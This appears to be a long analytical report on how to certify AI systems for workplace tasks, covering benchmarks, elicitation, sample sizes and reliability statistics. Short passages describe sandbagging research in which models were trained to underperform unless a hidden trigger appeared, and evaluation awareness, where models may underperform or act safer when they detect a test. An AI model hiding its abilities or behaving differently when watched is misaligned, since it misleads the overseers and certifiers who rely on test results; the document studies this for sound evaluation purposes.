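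Task inventories tend to divide work more finely than workers do. The 220 tasks that OpenAI has published from GDPval involve 208 of the 1,470 O*NET statements that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, and most of the tasks involve several statements at once. An accountant closing the month's books doesn't stop between one O*NET statement and the next. A certificate that copied O*NET's list would contain hundreds of divisions that don't exist in the actual work.

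A certifier who is certifying the whole role can avoid having to define tasks by drawing cases at random from the office's log and grading them all together. Each task then appears in the sample about as often as it does in the work, and the sample includes cases missing from every task list. But it contains few examples of rare tasks, and if the result is bad, the certifier has little idea which part of the role to take away from the system.

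### What a list of tasks leaves out

Some of what an employee does, such as noticing that something is wrong, belongs to no single task. Hong and colleagues tested models on Epoch AI's own work, including a job that involved carrying out a pilot experiment. GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low for the models it was studying that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have asked why so many answers were missing.

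An employee also works out what to do first and which information to wait for, but test tasks usually specify this in advance. GDPval's requests often explain where to find the data and how to approach the problem. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed such hints, cutting the requests to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. The AA-Briefcase test, from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, leaves much more for the model to work out. It covers projects of several weeks, with the information scattered over thousands of emails, chat threads, transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on just 3% of the tasks.

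Information can also get lost between tasks. Suppose one system reads the photographs of a damaged ceiling and another values the claim. The first can't determine whether the stain is new, but its form only has room for "water damage", so the second values the claim as if the question were settled. A person doing both jobs would remember the doubt. The specification therefore has to cover what each task passes on to the next, including any uncertainty.

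Introducing AI also creates new work, chiefly checking the system's output, that no inventory of the old role will include. Gan models how checking can fall behind. If software can check a fifth of the output and staff have time to check half of the rest, together they check 60%. If AI then doubles the volume without any change in staff numbers, they check only 40%.

A certifier can test for some of these abilities by planting errors in the test cases. It can put another customer's receipt in a claim, or supply two documents with contradictory dates, and count a confident settlement as a failure. The list of tasks should also include deciding which task a case belongs to, because every per-task certificate depends on that decision being correct.

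### Evaluations built from real work

GDPval covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks from their own work, and each task pairs a request with the finished work. Other experts in the same occupation graded the models by comparing a model's work with the human's without being told which was which, although Grok's name sometimes appeared in its work. Each comparison took over an hour on average, but two experts agreed only 71% of the time, so a certifier who relies on one grader per case will get a noisy result.

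Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original GDPval test, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of the published tasks. GPT-5.2 Thinking later reached 70.9%, according to Aigazine. Artificial Analysis has ranked newer models on GDPval, with Claude Opus 4.8 first in June 2026, but its scores compare models with each other and don't measure how often a model matches a professional.

A model can lose to a human expert and still do usable work, so these win rates are not pass rates. When experts looked again at the tasks GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". GDPval's five published tasks per occupation are too few to tell whether a model that often loses in a particular job is still usable, or whether one that often wins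 occasionally does something terrible.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole projects. Mazeika and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought or borrowed past work from freelancers and assembled 240 projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing up a floor plan. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, although agreement is easier to reach when nearly all the AI's work fails.

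At first, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. An automated judge calibrated on earlier models gave GPT-5.5 17.9%. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why the judge's figure was so much higher. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was malformed. A grader has to open the 3D file to see the fault, so a test that asked only for the picture might have passed the work.

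GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Part of the difference may come from errors compounding over more steps, since a system that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, independently, gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. But the two tests also cover different work, so the gap doesn't measure what happens when the same work gets longer. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing and web search, while the Remote Labor Index projects include a great deal of design, video, audio and 3D modelling.

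The two tests also gave different results on whether longer work is harder for AI. The models' win rates fell steadily on GDPval as the human completion time rose, but didn't fall at all on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety notes that the models still can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled professional, yet can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A certifier who judges how hard tasks are for AI by how long employees spend on them may be badly wrong.

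Epoch AI's study is much smaller but closer to what a deployer would do. It grew out of researcher Anson Ho's earlier attempt to automate his own job at Epoch, in which AI failed every task. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 version used 11 tasks drawn from the group's work. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, produced a cluttered chart even after being given many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

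Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have the same score on Epoch AI's index of general capability (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). Neither met the group's standard for employees when Hong tested them in November 2026. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but found it bad at software engineering. A general index would give a deployer no reason to prefer either model, and a deployer who borrowed somebody else's task set might choose the wrong one. Epoch's tasks are few and come from one research group, so its results won't carry over to an insurer any better.

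Tests of isolated tasks are the natural basis for per-task certification, because they show where a system fails and a certifier can repeat them enough times to measure how often. But in these tests someone has already found the right files, asked the right question and decided what to do next. Tests of whole projects include much of that work, though not all of it. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to people and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. A failed project also gives the certifier little guidance on which tasks to approve, because the system may have done nine of its ten parts well enough.

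A deployer can test both single tasks and complete cases from its own work. The certifier uses the task tests to decide what to approve, then checks the list of tasks by running some complete cases from the office's files, from the first email to the final letter. If the system does every listed task in a case correctly and the case still goes wrong, something is missing from the list.

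## Finding out what the model can do under working conditions

An AI system may fail a test because the model lacks the ability or because somebody set the system up badly. If the insurer's software shrinks every phone photograph before the model receives it, the system will misread receipts however good the model is. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test through better instructions, tools, training or repeated attempts. A certifier who does no elicitation will leave people doing work the system could do. But too much elicitation, or the wrong kind, will lead the certifier to measure a system that nobody is going to use.

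### How far elicitation moves a score

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release, has a checklist for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as training them with five to twenty times more computing power, though the gain depends heavily on the method and the task.

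Rewriting the instructions takes the least effort of any method, but its effects are hard to predict. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared elaborate instructions with a simple request to reason step by step. The elaborate instructions did better on GPT-4o, but on GPT-5 they scored 2.36 percentage points lower than the simple request over 1,317 problems. A deployer that has spent months perfecting its instructions for one model may therefore get worse performance from the next model by reusing them.

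Another method is to change the model's tools or its scaffold, the software that controls what the model sees, carries out its actions and determines when it stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. On 15 retail customer-service tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by four tasks, though chance could account for about two.

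The scaffold doesn't always affect success so much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three downloadable models on 642 coding tasks with three scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, though the scaffolds' success rates could still differ by a few percentage points. The scaffold had a larger effect on the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

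*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without improving its overall score. If the system's competence is uneven, a new scaffold can change which tasks it fails and make a list of approved tasks drawn up with the old scaffold wrong, even when the average score stays the same.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of the task. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained two of five models to do badly on some tests unless the input contained a hidden trigger, and another team had to work out which two. Changing the instructions helped little because it raised the scores of normal models about as much, sometimes with text unrelated to the task. Fine-tuning on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It also raised a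 normal model's score on hard science questions by 10 points, so an ordinary test can understate what a normal model can do.

A model can be given more computing time and repeated attempts without new training. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models, the newest of them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, far larger token budgets than tests usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 percentage points on average, although the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against physicians' criteria, an even larger increase added only 0.3 points.

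The same researchers let the models submit new answers and counted the best one, which added between 6 and 17 points depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the software showed the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 points when it didn't.

### The highest level and the reliable level

AISI's researchers developed these practices largely to find dangerous abilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the large AI developers' industry body, likewise lists proper elicitation among the things an evaluator needs to tell whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a serious cyberattack. These evaluators want to find the highest level a model could reach, because an attacker can try many prompts and keep the one answer that works. Attackers also have time, and *The Elicitation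 Game* notes that people have sometimes drawn out hidden abilities long after a model's release.

A certifier of competence wants to know what level the system will reliably reach in the certified configuration. A customer claiming for a collapsed ceiling gets one settlement letter, not the best of ten. McFadyen and colleagues set the pass mark on HealthBench at the median score. A single attempt passed 50% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts passed 78% of the time. The 78% figure is the relevant measure of risk if an attacker can tell which answer is good. A patient with ten conflicting answers usually can't tell, so a clinic should go by the 50% figure.

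A single score can be too low for one purpose and too high for another. In their main results, McFadyen and colleagues credited a model with the best of up to 999 submissions. The resulting scores are too low for estimating what a determined expert could get out of the model, since the researchers used one simple scaffold and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. The same scores are too high for a clinic. When the researchers counted only a model's first or last submission, without feedback, scores fell on most of the benchmarks, and they fell most on HealthBench, where models replaced good answers with worse ones. Scores didn't fall on SWE-bench Pro, where models kept correct answers once they had found them.

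The certifier should therefore use the methods that the office will use in its daily work, and no others. If software checks the arithmetic in every settlement, the system can retry a calculation that fails the check, and the certifier can count the improved result. A retry doesn't count if it depends on a grader who already knows the right settlement, because the office won't have one. The certifier also shouldn't test with five million tokens per claim if the deployer intends to pay for fifty thousand.

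A certifier should also worry more about eliciting too much than too little, unlike an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities, who can do great harm by missing one. If the certifier elicits too little, the people already doing the task keep doing it, which wastes money but creates no new risk for customers. So when the certifier can't tell whether an improvement will last in daily use, it is safer to leave it out of the test.

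### What belongs in the certified configuration

The certificate has to describe the setup in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, counts the instructions, tools, environment handling and retry rules as part of what a test measures. It calls for every published score to come with the versions of the model, scaffold, environment and test set. For the insurer, the certificate should also list the token limit, the library of policy documents that the system can search, and every point at which a person or program checks the output.

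Details that seem too minor to record can determine whether a system works. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two of the scaffolds used a different copy of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) than the grader did, and 13 trials were lost as a result.

Per-task certification lets each task have its own configuration. The insurer could give the receipt reader full-size images but no access to customers' accounts, and give the letter writer account access but no full-size images. An improvement then has to work only for the task it was meant for. With whole-role certification, one configuration normally has to serve every task, so a change that helps one task can harm another. An instruction to query every doubtful date might improve the handling of disputed claims but send other customers needless questions. The certifier would have to repeat the whole assessment after each such change. Separate configurations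 avoid this, but somebody has to maintain them all, and a case sent to the wrong one may be handled without the necessary tools or information.

### When the system fails a task

Before any testing starts, the certifier should divide the available cases into a practice set and a set that nobody working on the system may see. If the system then fails a task, the certifier can proceed as follows:

1. Read the failed runs to find out what went wrong. Repair missing attachments, broken tools and grading errors, and look just as hard for grading errors among the successes.
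2. Retry with better elicitation on the practice cases, using only methods that the office will keep.
3. If the failure disappears, write the new setup into the configuration and test it on fresh cases. Include cases from any other task that shares the configuration.
4. If the failure remains after an agreed amount of effort, exclude the task and leave it to people.

In an invented example, the insurer's system mishandles 12 of 60 practice claims that arrive as phone photographs. In seven of them, the software had shrunk the pictures so much that the receipts were illegible. In the other five, the system mistook an old stain for new damage. The staff restore the pictures to full size and instruct the system to ask when the customer first noticed the stain. The system then fails on 2 of the same 60 claims and on 5 of 60 new ones. The certifier should rely on the result from the new claims,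 and if a failure rate of about 8% is too high for this task, the handlers should keep doing it.

The practice result was better partly because the staff had fitted the setup to those claims. Taylor and colleagues found an extreme case of this when they trained models on one winning or drawn game of tic-tac-toe. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could succeed every time by repeating the moves in the example. Most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, but those scores are very weak evidence of how well the models would play against any other opponent. Worked examples in the instructions can also spoil a test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* mentions a customer-service benchmark whose official worked examples overlapped with its own test cases.

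Luck also inflates the score of a setup that the staff chose because it scored well. Suppose they try 20 versions of the instructions on the same 100 cases, and each version would succeed 90% of the time in the long run. The scores will typically land about 3 points above or below 90, and if they vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 95 or 96. The staff will choose that version, but it will still succeed only 90% of the time at work. Taylor and colleagues did something similar on purpose, keeping whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test. That is a sensible way to look for a model's upper limit, but it would invalidate a certificate.

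Fresh cases protect against this only if the certifier doesn't keep testing until the system passes. If an unfit system has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. The certifier should set a limit on retests in advance and record any failed tests in the certificate.

### How a test differs from ordinary work

Even fresh test cases can be easier than the real work, because the people who prepare them tend to tidy them. They straighten a crooked scan or add a missing receipt so that graders can agree on the right answer. On the job, the system will get incomplete files and have to notice what is missing. Customers will also change their story, answer a different question from the one the system asked, or try to inflate a claim. In the test on 15 customer-service tasks, another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played every customer, and real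 customers are probably less cooperative.

The test cases may also have been in the system's training data. McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have been trained on some of the public problems in FrontierMath, one of their benchmarks. A deployer can avoid this by testing with its own claims from after the model's training ended, provided they have never left the company. It should keep the bad scans and contradictory dates as they arrived, and ask a few experienced handlers to play the difficult customers they remember. All these differences inflate test results, so a score on tidy or familiar cases is an upper estimate of how well the system will do at work.

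Models also increasingly recognise tests. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model that does so may underperform on purpose or behave more safely than it otherwise would. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, which would make a difference between behaviour in tests and in use harder to catch once a system is deployed. In Anthropic's audits, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

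Anthropic's audits tested safety, and it is less obvious why a model would treat an insurance claim differently because it might be a test. A certifier still can't assume that a system that checked every date in the test will do so on a busy afternoon. One precaution is to add unmarked test cases to the ordinary queue and compare the failure rate there with the rate in the original test. If the system does clearly worse in the queue, the certificate should use the queue's failure rate.

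## How many test cases a certificate needs

A system that makes no mistakes in a test may still fail at work, and the number of test cases limits how often. Suppose the system fails on a fraction p of all cases and the certifier draws n cases independently of each other. The chance that it gets them all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

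(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). The certifier can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would pass all n test cases less than 5% of the time. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out that this confidence isn't the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n.

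Showing that a system fails at a task less than 0.5% of the time takes about 600 test cases with no failures, so showing it for each of ten tasks takes about 6,000. A phase of 250 patients, like the one in Utah's prescribing pilots, can only show a failure rate below about 1.2%, even with no failures.

Testing ten tasks separately also gives the certifier ten chances to approve a bad one by luck. If all ten were just over the limit, at least one would pass about 40% of the time. To keep the chance of any wrong approval to 5%, the certifier can divide that 5% among the tasks, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests when several limits must hold at once. Each task then gets 0.5% and needs about 1,060 clean cases. A certifier who approves the role only if all ten tasks pass can stay with 600 each, because a wrong approval would require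 a bad task to pass its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Many offices won't have enough cases for this. If a task makes up 4% of an office's cases, the office needs a file of 15,000 to get 600 cases of that task. With only 40 cases, a system could pass every one and still plausibly have a failure rate as high as 7%. *RubricWorld* (2026), a method for improving AI graders, labels a claim "unsupported" if no possible result on the available sample could establish it. Certificates could use the same label so that readers don't mistake a shortage of cases for a pass.

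### Allowing a few failures

A test that permits no failures rejects many good systems. A system with a failure rate of 0.5% passes the 600-case test only 5% of the time, as intended, but a system with a failure rate of 0.1% is rejected 45% of the time. To reject fewer good systems, the certifier can use a larger test and allow a few failures, as long as it fixes the number of allowed failures in advance. Passing the test in any row below gives the same 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 0.5%.

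| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 950 | 75% | 31% |
| 2 | 1,260 | 87% | 39% |
| 3 | 1,550 | 93% | 46% |

The extra cases help much less when a system's true failure rate is half the limit. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests the reliability of AI control policies, likewise reports that the number of cases needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate nears the limit. A deployer should therefore look for a system that is several times better than the limit or expect to run a very large test, and shouldn't relax the limit afterwards. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs first, and leave only the measurement to the test.

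### A fixed number of cases for each task

In the invented ten-task role, the system fails 0.5% of the time on nine tasks and 20% of the time on the tenth, which makes up 4% of the cases. If a certifier assesses the whole role by drawing 100 cases at random, about four will come from the weak task. Each case has a 0.8% chance of being a weak-task failure, so the chance of seeing none is 0.992¹⁰⁰, or 45%.

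Stratified sampling takes a set number of cases from each task. With 14 per task, or 140 in total, the chance of seeing no weak-task failure drops to about 4%. Detecting that the system is bad at a task takes far fewer cases than proving it is good at one, so it makes sense to screen every task with a small sample before running 600 cases on any of them.

To get the failure rate for the whole role from a stratified test, the certifier has to weight each task's result by that task's share of the cases. The ten failure rates in the example have a simple average of 2.45%, but the system would fail on 1.28% of the office's cases.

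If the certifier mainly wants a precise figure for the whole role, the classic method is Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) applies to testing models on a limited budget. Neyman allocation makes each task's sample size proportional to the task's share of the role multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. Out of 1,000 cases, the weak task would get about 190, compared with 40 if the certifier went by share alone. The certifier has to estimate the standard deviations first, perhaps from the screening sample.

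Stratifying may reduce the number of cases needed only modestly. On a set of exam questions, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a smaller model to predict where results would vary most. This cut the mean squared error to about 84% of what simple random sampling gave, while dividing the sample equally or proportionally among strata cut it to about 91%. For per-task certification, the main benefit of stratifying is that every task gets enough cases for its own limit.

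### Stopping early

If a system fails five of the first twenty cases on a task, running all 600 is wasteful. But a certifier can't apply the 3/n rule after every batch and stop when the result looks good. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a team that watches a reliability dashboard and ships when the number is high enough. Like retesting a system until it passes, this gives the system repeated chances to pass by luck, so the risk of wrongly passing it is no longer limited to 5%.

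The remedy in that work is to treat testing as a series of bets. For a failure-rate limit of 0.5%, the certifier could start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 0.999/0.995 (about 1.004) after each success and by 1/5 after each failure. Each factor is the probability of that result for a system that fails 0.1% of the time, divided by its probability for one that fails 0.5% of the time. If the score reaches 20, the task passes. A system whose failure rate is at or above the limit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the certifier checks the score.

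Under this rule, approval takes about 750 cases without a failure instead of 600, and each failure adds about 400 cases. If only 2,000 cases are available, the certifier can stop at the fourth failure, because the score can no longer reach 20 before the cases run out. A system that fails 20% of the time on a task will typically reach its fourth failure after about 20 cases. A system that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 90% chance of passing within the 2,000 cases.

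The number of cases needed depends heavily on the choice of rule. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule that is also valid whenever the tester stops, but its formula would require about 130,000 clean cases for a limit of 0.5%. The rule's margin of error is the same whether failures are common or rare, so it works poorly for very low limits.

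### Borrowing evidence from other tasks

Testing each task separately ignores that the same AI model does all ten. A hierarchical model treats the tasks' failure rates as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the results. It then pulls each task's estimate towards the average, most strongly for tasks with few cases. This method, called partial pooling, makes the estimates less noisy. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends it for benchmarks in which some tasks have far fewer questions than others.

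When competence is uneven, pooling results across tasks can hide the weakness the certifier is looking for. Suppose a system fails 4 of 20 cases on its weak task, which suggests a failure rate of 20% on that task. If the results on the nine good tasks count as much as 100 earlier cases with one failure, the pooled estimate is 5 in 120, or about 4%.

The problem can be worse if the certifier tries only ten weak-task cases, because there is an 11% chance of seeing no failures. Ten cases without a failure, taken alone, leave failure rates of up to 26% plausible, so the certifier would know to test more. The pooled estimate, however, is 1 in 110, or 0.9%, which looks nearly good enough. A well-fitted model pulls a task's estimate toward the average less strongly when tasks differ a lot, but nine similar tasks provide little evidence that the tenth is different.

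Pooling is safer among cases that probably share the same weaknesses, such as burst-pipe claims from different regions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly pools subdomains within a domain but treats the domains as independent. A certifier can also fit both pooled and separate models, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did for five tasks. If their estimates for a task differ, the certifier should use the separate one, since wrongly approving a system for a task it does poorly is usually worse than testing it more.

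### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A certifier who reruns cases to tell random failures from repeatable ones can also measure how consistent the system is. If the system succeeds on a case with probability p, and k attempts are independent, then:

- the chance of success in at least one attempt, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- the chance of success in all k attempts, known as pass^k, is pᵏ

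A system that succeeds on 90% of attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it will succeed on all eight only 43% of the time. When the number of test runs is limited, estimating the chance of k successes in k attempts by raising the observed success rate to the power k gives too high a figure on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) instead calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. For 18 successes in 20 runs and k = 8, that gives 35%.

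Averaged over many cases, pass^k, the chance that a system gets a case right on all k attempts, shows whether failures are spread across cases or concentrated in a few. A system with a 90% chance of success on each attempt at every case has a pass^8 of 43%. A system that always gets nine cases in ten right and always fails the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. An insurer that handles each claim once will see the same failure rate from both, even though only the first system's failures are random.

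Current systems seem to be somewhere in between. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models complete 45 audit workpapers eight times each. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, met every criterion in 69% of attempts, and did so in all eight attempts on 44% of the workpapers. If its chance of success had been 69% on every workpaper, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on only 5% of them. Most of its failures must therefore have come from particular workpapers, which helps a certifier who can work out what those have in common.

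Measuring whether a system succeeds at least once can also rank systems differently from measuring whether it succeeds every time. In *Bank-World* (2026), a Gemini model succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 19 of 25 banking tasks, and a Claude Opus model did so on 17. But the Opus model succeeded in all eight attempts on six tasks, and the Gemini model did so on none. Consistency also varies by type of task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was consistent on cases where the right decision was to stop. On cases that called for diverting the work, 11 of 13 agents didn't get any case right in all three attempts.

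For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each case, using general research questions and airline customer-service requests. The newest models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They scored consistency on each case as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, so the score is 1 if the attempts all succeed or all fail and 0 if half succeed. Consistency had improved little over 24 months of releases, although accuracy had risen steadily, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87. The score means little without the success rate, because an agent that fails every time counts as consistent. One agent scores 0.80 but succeeds only 16.7% of the time.

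Training can make a model more consistent. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training, using the 507 simulated business tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026). In banking support, for example, its success rate per attempt rose from 48% to 62%. But when each version had twenty attempts at every task, the two performed almost equally well. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes do.

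### Related cases and mistaken graders

Running a case eight times doesn't turn it into eight cases. If a certifier runs M cases N times each, Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of the average success rate is:

τ²/M + q/(NM)

Here τ² measures how much the chance of success differs between cases, and q is the average variance between runs of the same case. More runs per case shrink only the second term. In their example of 20 simulated cases with 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate cases gave 2.5 points, which made the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

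Different cases can be related too. Suppose the system handles 600 claims without a failure, but the claims come from 60 storms, ten from each. If the claims from one storm always succeed or fail together, the certifier has only 60 independent cases and can show only that the failure rate is below 5%, rather than below 0.5%. Real claims are probably less closely linked, but it is still better to draw them from many months, customers and offices.

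Grading errors also affect these numbers. If a grader catches only 70% of bad work, it takes about 860 cases with no reported failures to support the 0.5% limit. A grader that wrongly rejects 2% of good work will report about 12 failures in 600 cases, even if the system handled every one correctly. Faulty answer keys have similar effects. For the airline requests, Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 cases because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

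*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct an average score for an AI grader's two error rates. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can greatly magnify mistakes if the grader is weak and its error rates were measured on different material. At failure rates below 1%, it is safer to have people check every reported failure and a sample of the passes. The certifier can also plant known errors to see how many the grader misses.

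### Failures too rare to count

By the 3/n rule, it takes 300,000 test cases without this error to show that a system sends a customer's papers to a stranger at most once in 100,000 cases. For aviation's limit of one failure in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the figure at about three billion runs.

Researchers have tried to estimate rare failures with far fewer runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks an unlikely failure into a chain of likelier steps and multiplies their probabilities. If a system opens the wrong file once in 100 cases, copies the address from it once in 100 of those, and sends the letter once in 10 of those, the failure happens once in 100,000 cases, though each step is common enough to measure. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues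 (2026) focus their sampling on half-written outputs that seem to be heading for the failure. Their method relies on signals from inside the model, which a deployer using a commercial model usually can't see.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each of many queries was to produce a given bad behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, which let the researchers forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

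These methods are good for finding dangerous cases before customers do, but a certificate shouldn't rest on them alone. Testers have to specify the failure in advance, and a forecast holds only if the trend continues. If the system fails because of a feature that none of the test cases had, the forecast will underestimate how often it fails.

A test designed to provoke a failure can also provide as much evidence as many ordinary ones. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that would trigger the failure 90% of the time in an unsafe system and 10% of the time in an acceptable one. If the unsafe system fails on 1 in 1,000 ordinary prompts and the acceptable one on 1 in 2,000, passing this test once is as strong evidence that a system is acceptable as passing about 4,400 ordinary prompts. But a certifier will rarely know how often the procedure would trigger the failure in each kind of system.

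The deployer can often do better by changing the system so that fewer cases are dangerous. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that if a proof rules out failure for all but 1% of inputs, testers need only 1% as many runs. The insurer might use software that always takes the address on file, except for the 1% of customers who have just moved. The certifier could then test only those customers' cases, and 3,000 without a failure would be enough.

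A second check on every letter works in much the same way. If the system addresses at most 1 letter in 1,000 wrongly, and the check misses at most 1 wrong address in 100, a stranger gets the papers at most once in 100,000 letters. Showing both error rates with 95% confidence overall takes about 3,700 letters, all correctly addressed, and 370 planted errors, all caught. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the system's real ones, so the certifier should model them on mistakes the system has made.

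## Predicting performance on tasks that were not tested

A test on 600 randomly drawn claims supports a conclusion about other claims from the same source. It provides no direct evidence about a new kind of policy, a new broker's forms or a type of damage that did not appear in that source. To certify a system for such cases, the certifier has to infer how it will handle them from how it handled others. Under per-task certification, the untested cases belong to a task that the certifier tested, while whole-role certification also requires inferences about tasks that nobody tested.

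People routinely predict how well someone will do on untested tasks from how well they did on tested ones, and professional examinations depend on this inference. The inference often misleads people when they apply it to AI systems.

### What people conclude from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from a model's answers. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including academic subjects, law and logic puzzles.

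Most random pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged. The changes that did occur were consistent enough that a small language model could learn to predict which pairs would cause them. People reacted more to wrong answers than to right ones.

The AI models didn't behave as people expected. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked football players who swapped positions, then failed a nearly identical puzzle. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic sum wrong. In both cases, seeing the first answer had made participants more confident that the model would answer the second question correctly.

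In an example from the study, one model can do only arithmetic. A stronger model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will make no mistakes. A user impressed by the second model's calculus may give it all three kinds of problem, and if the three kinds are equally common, it will fail a third of the time.

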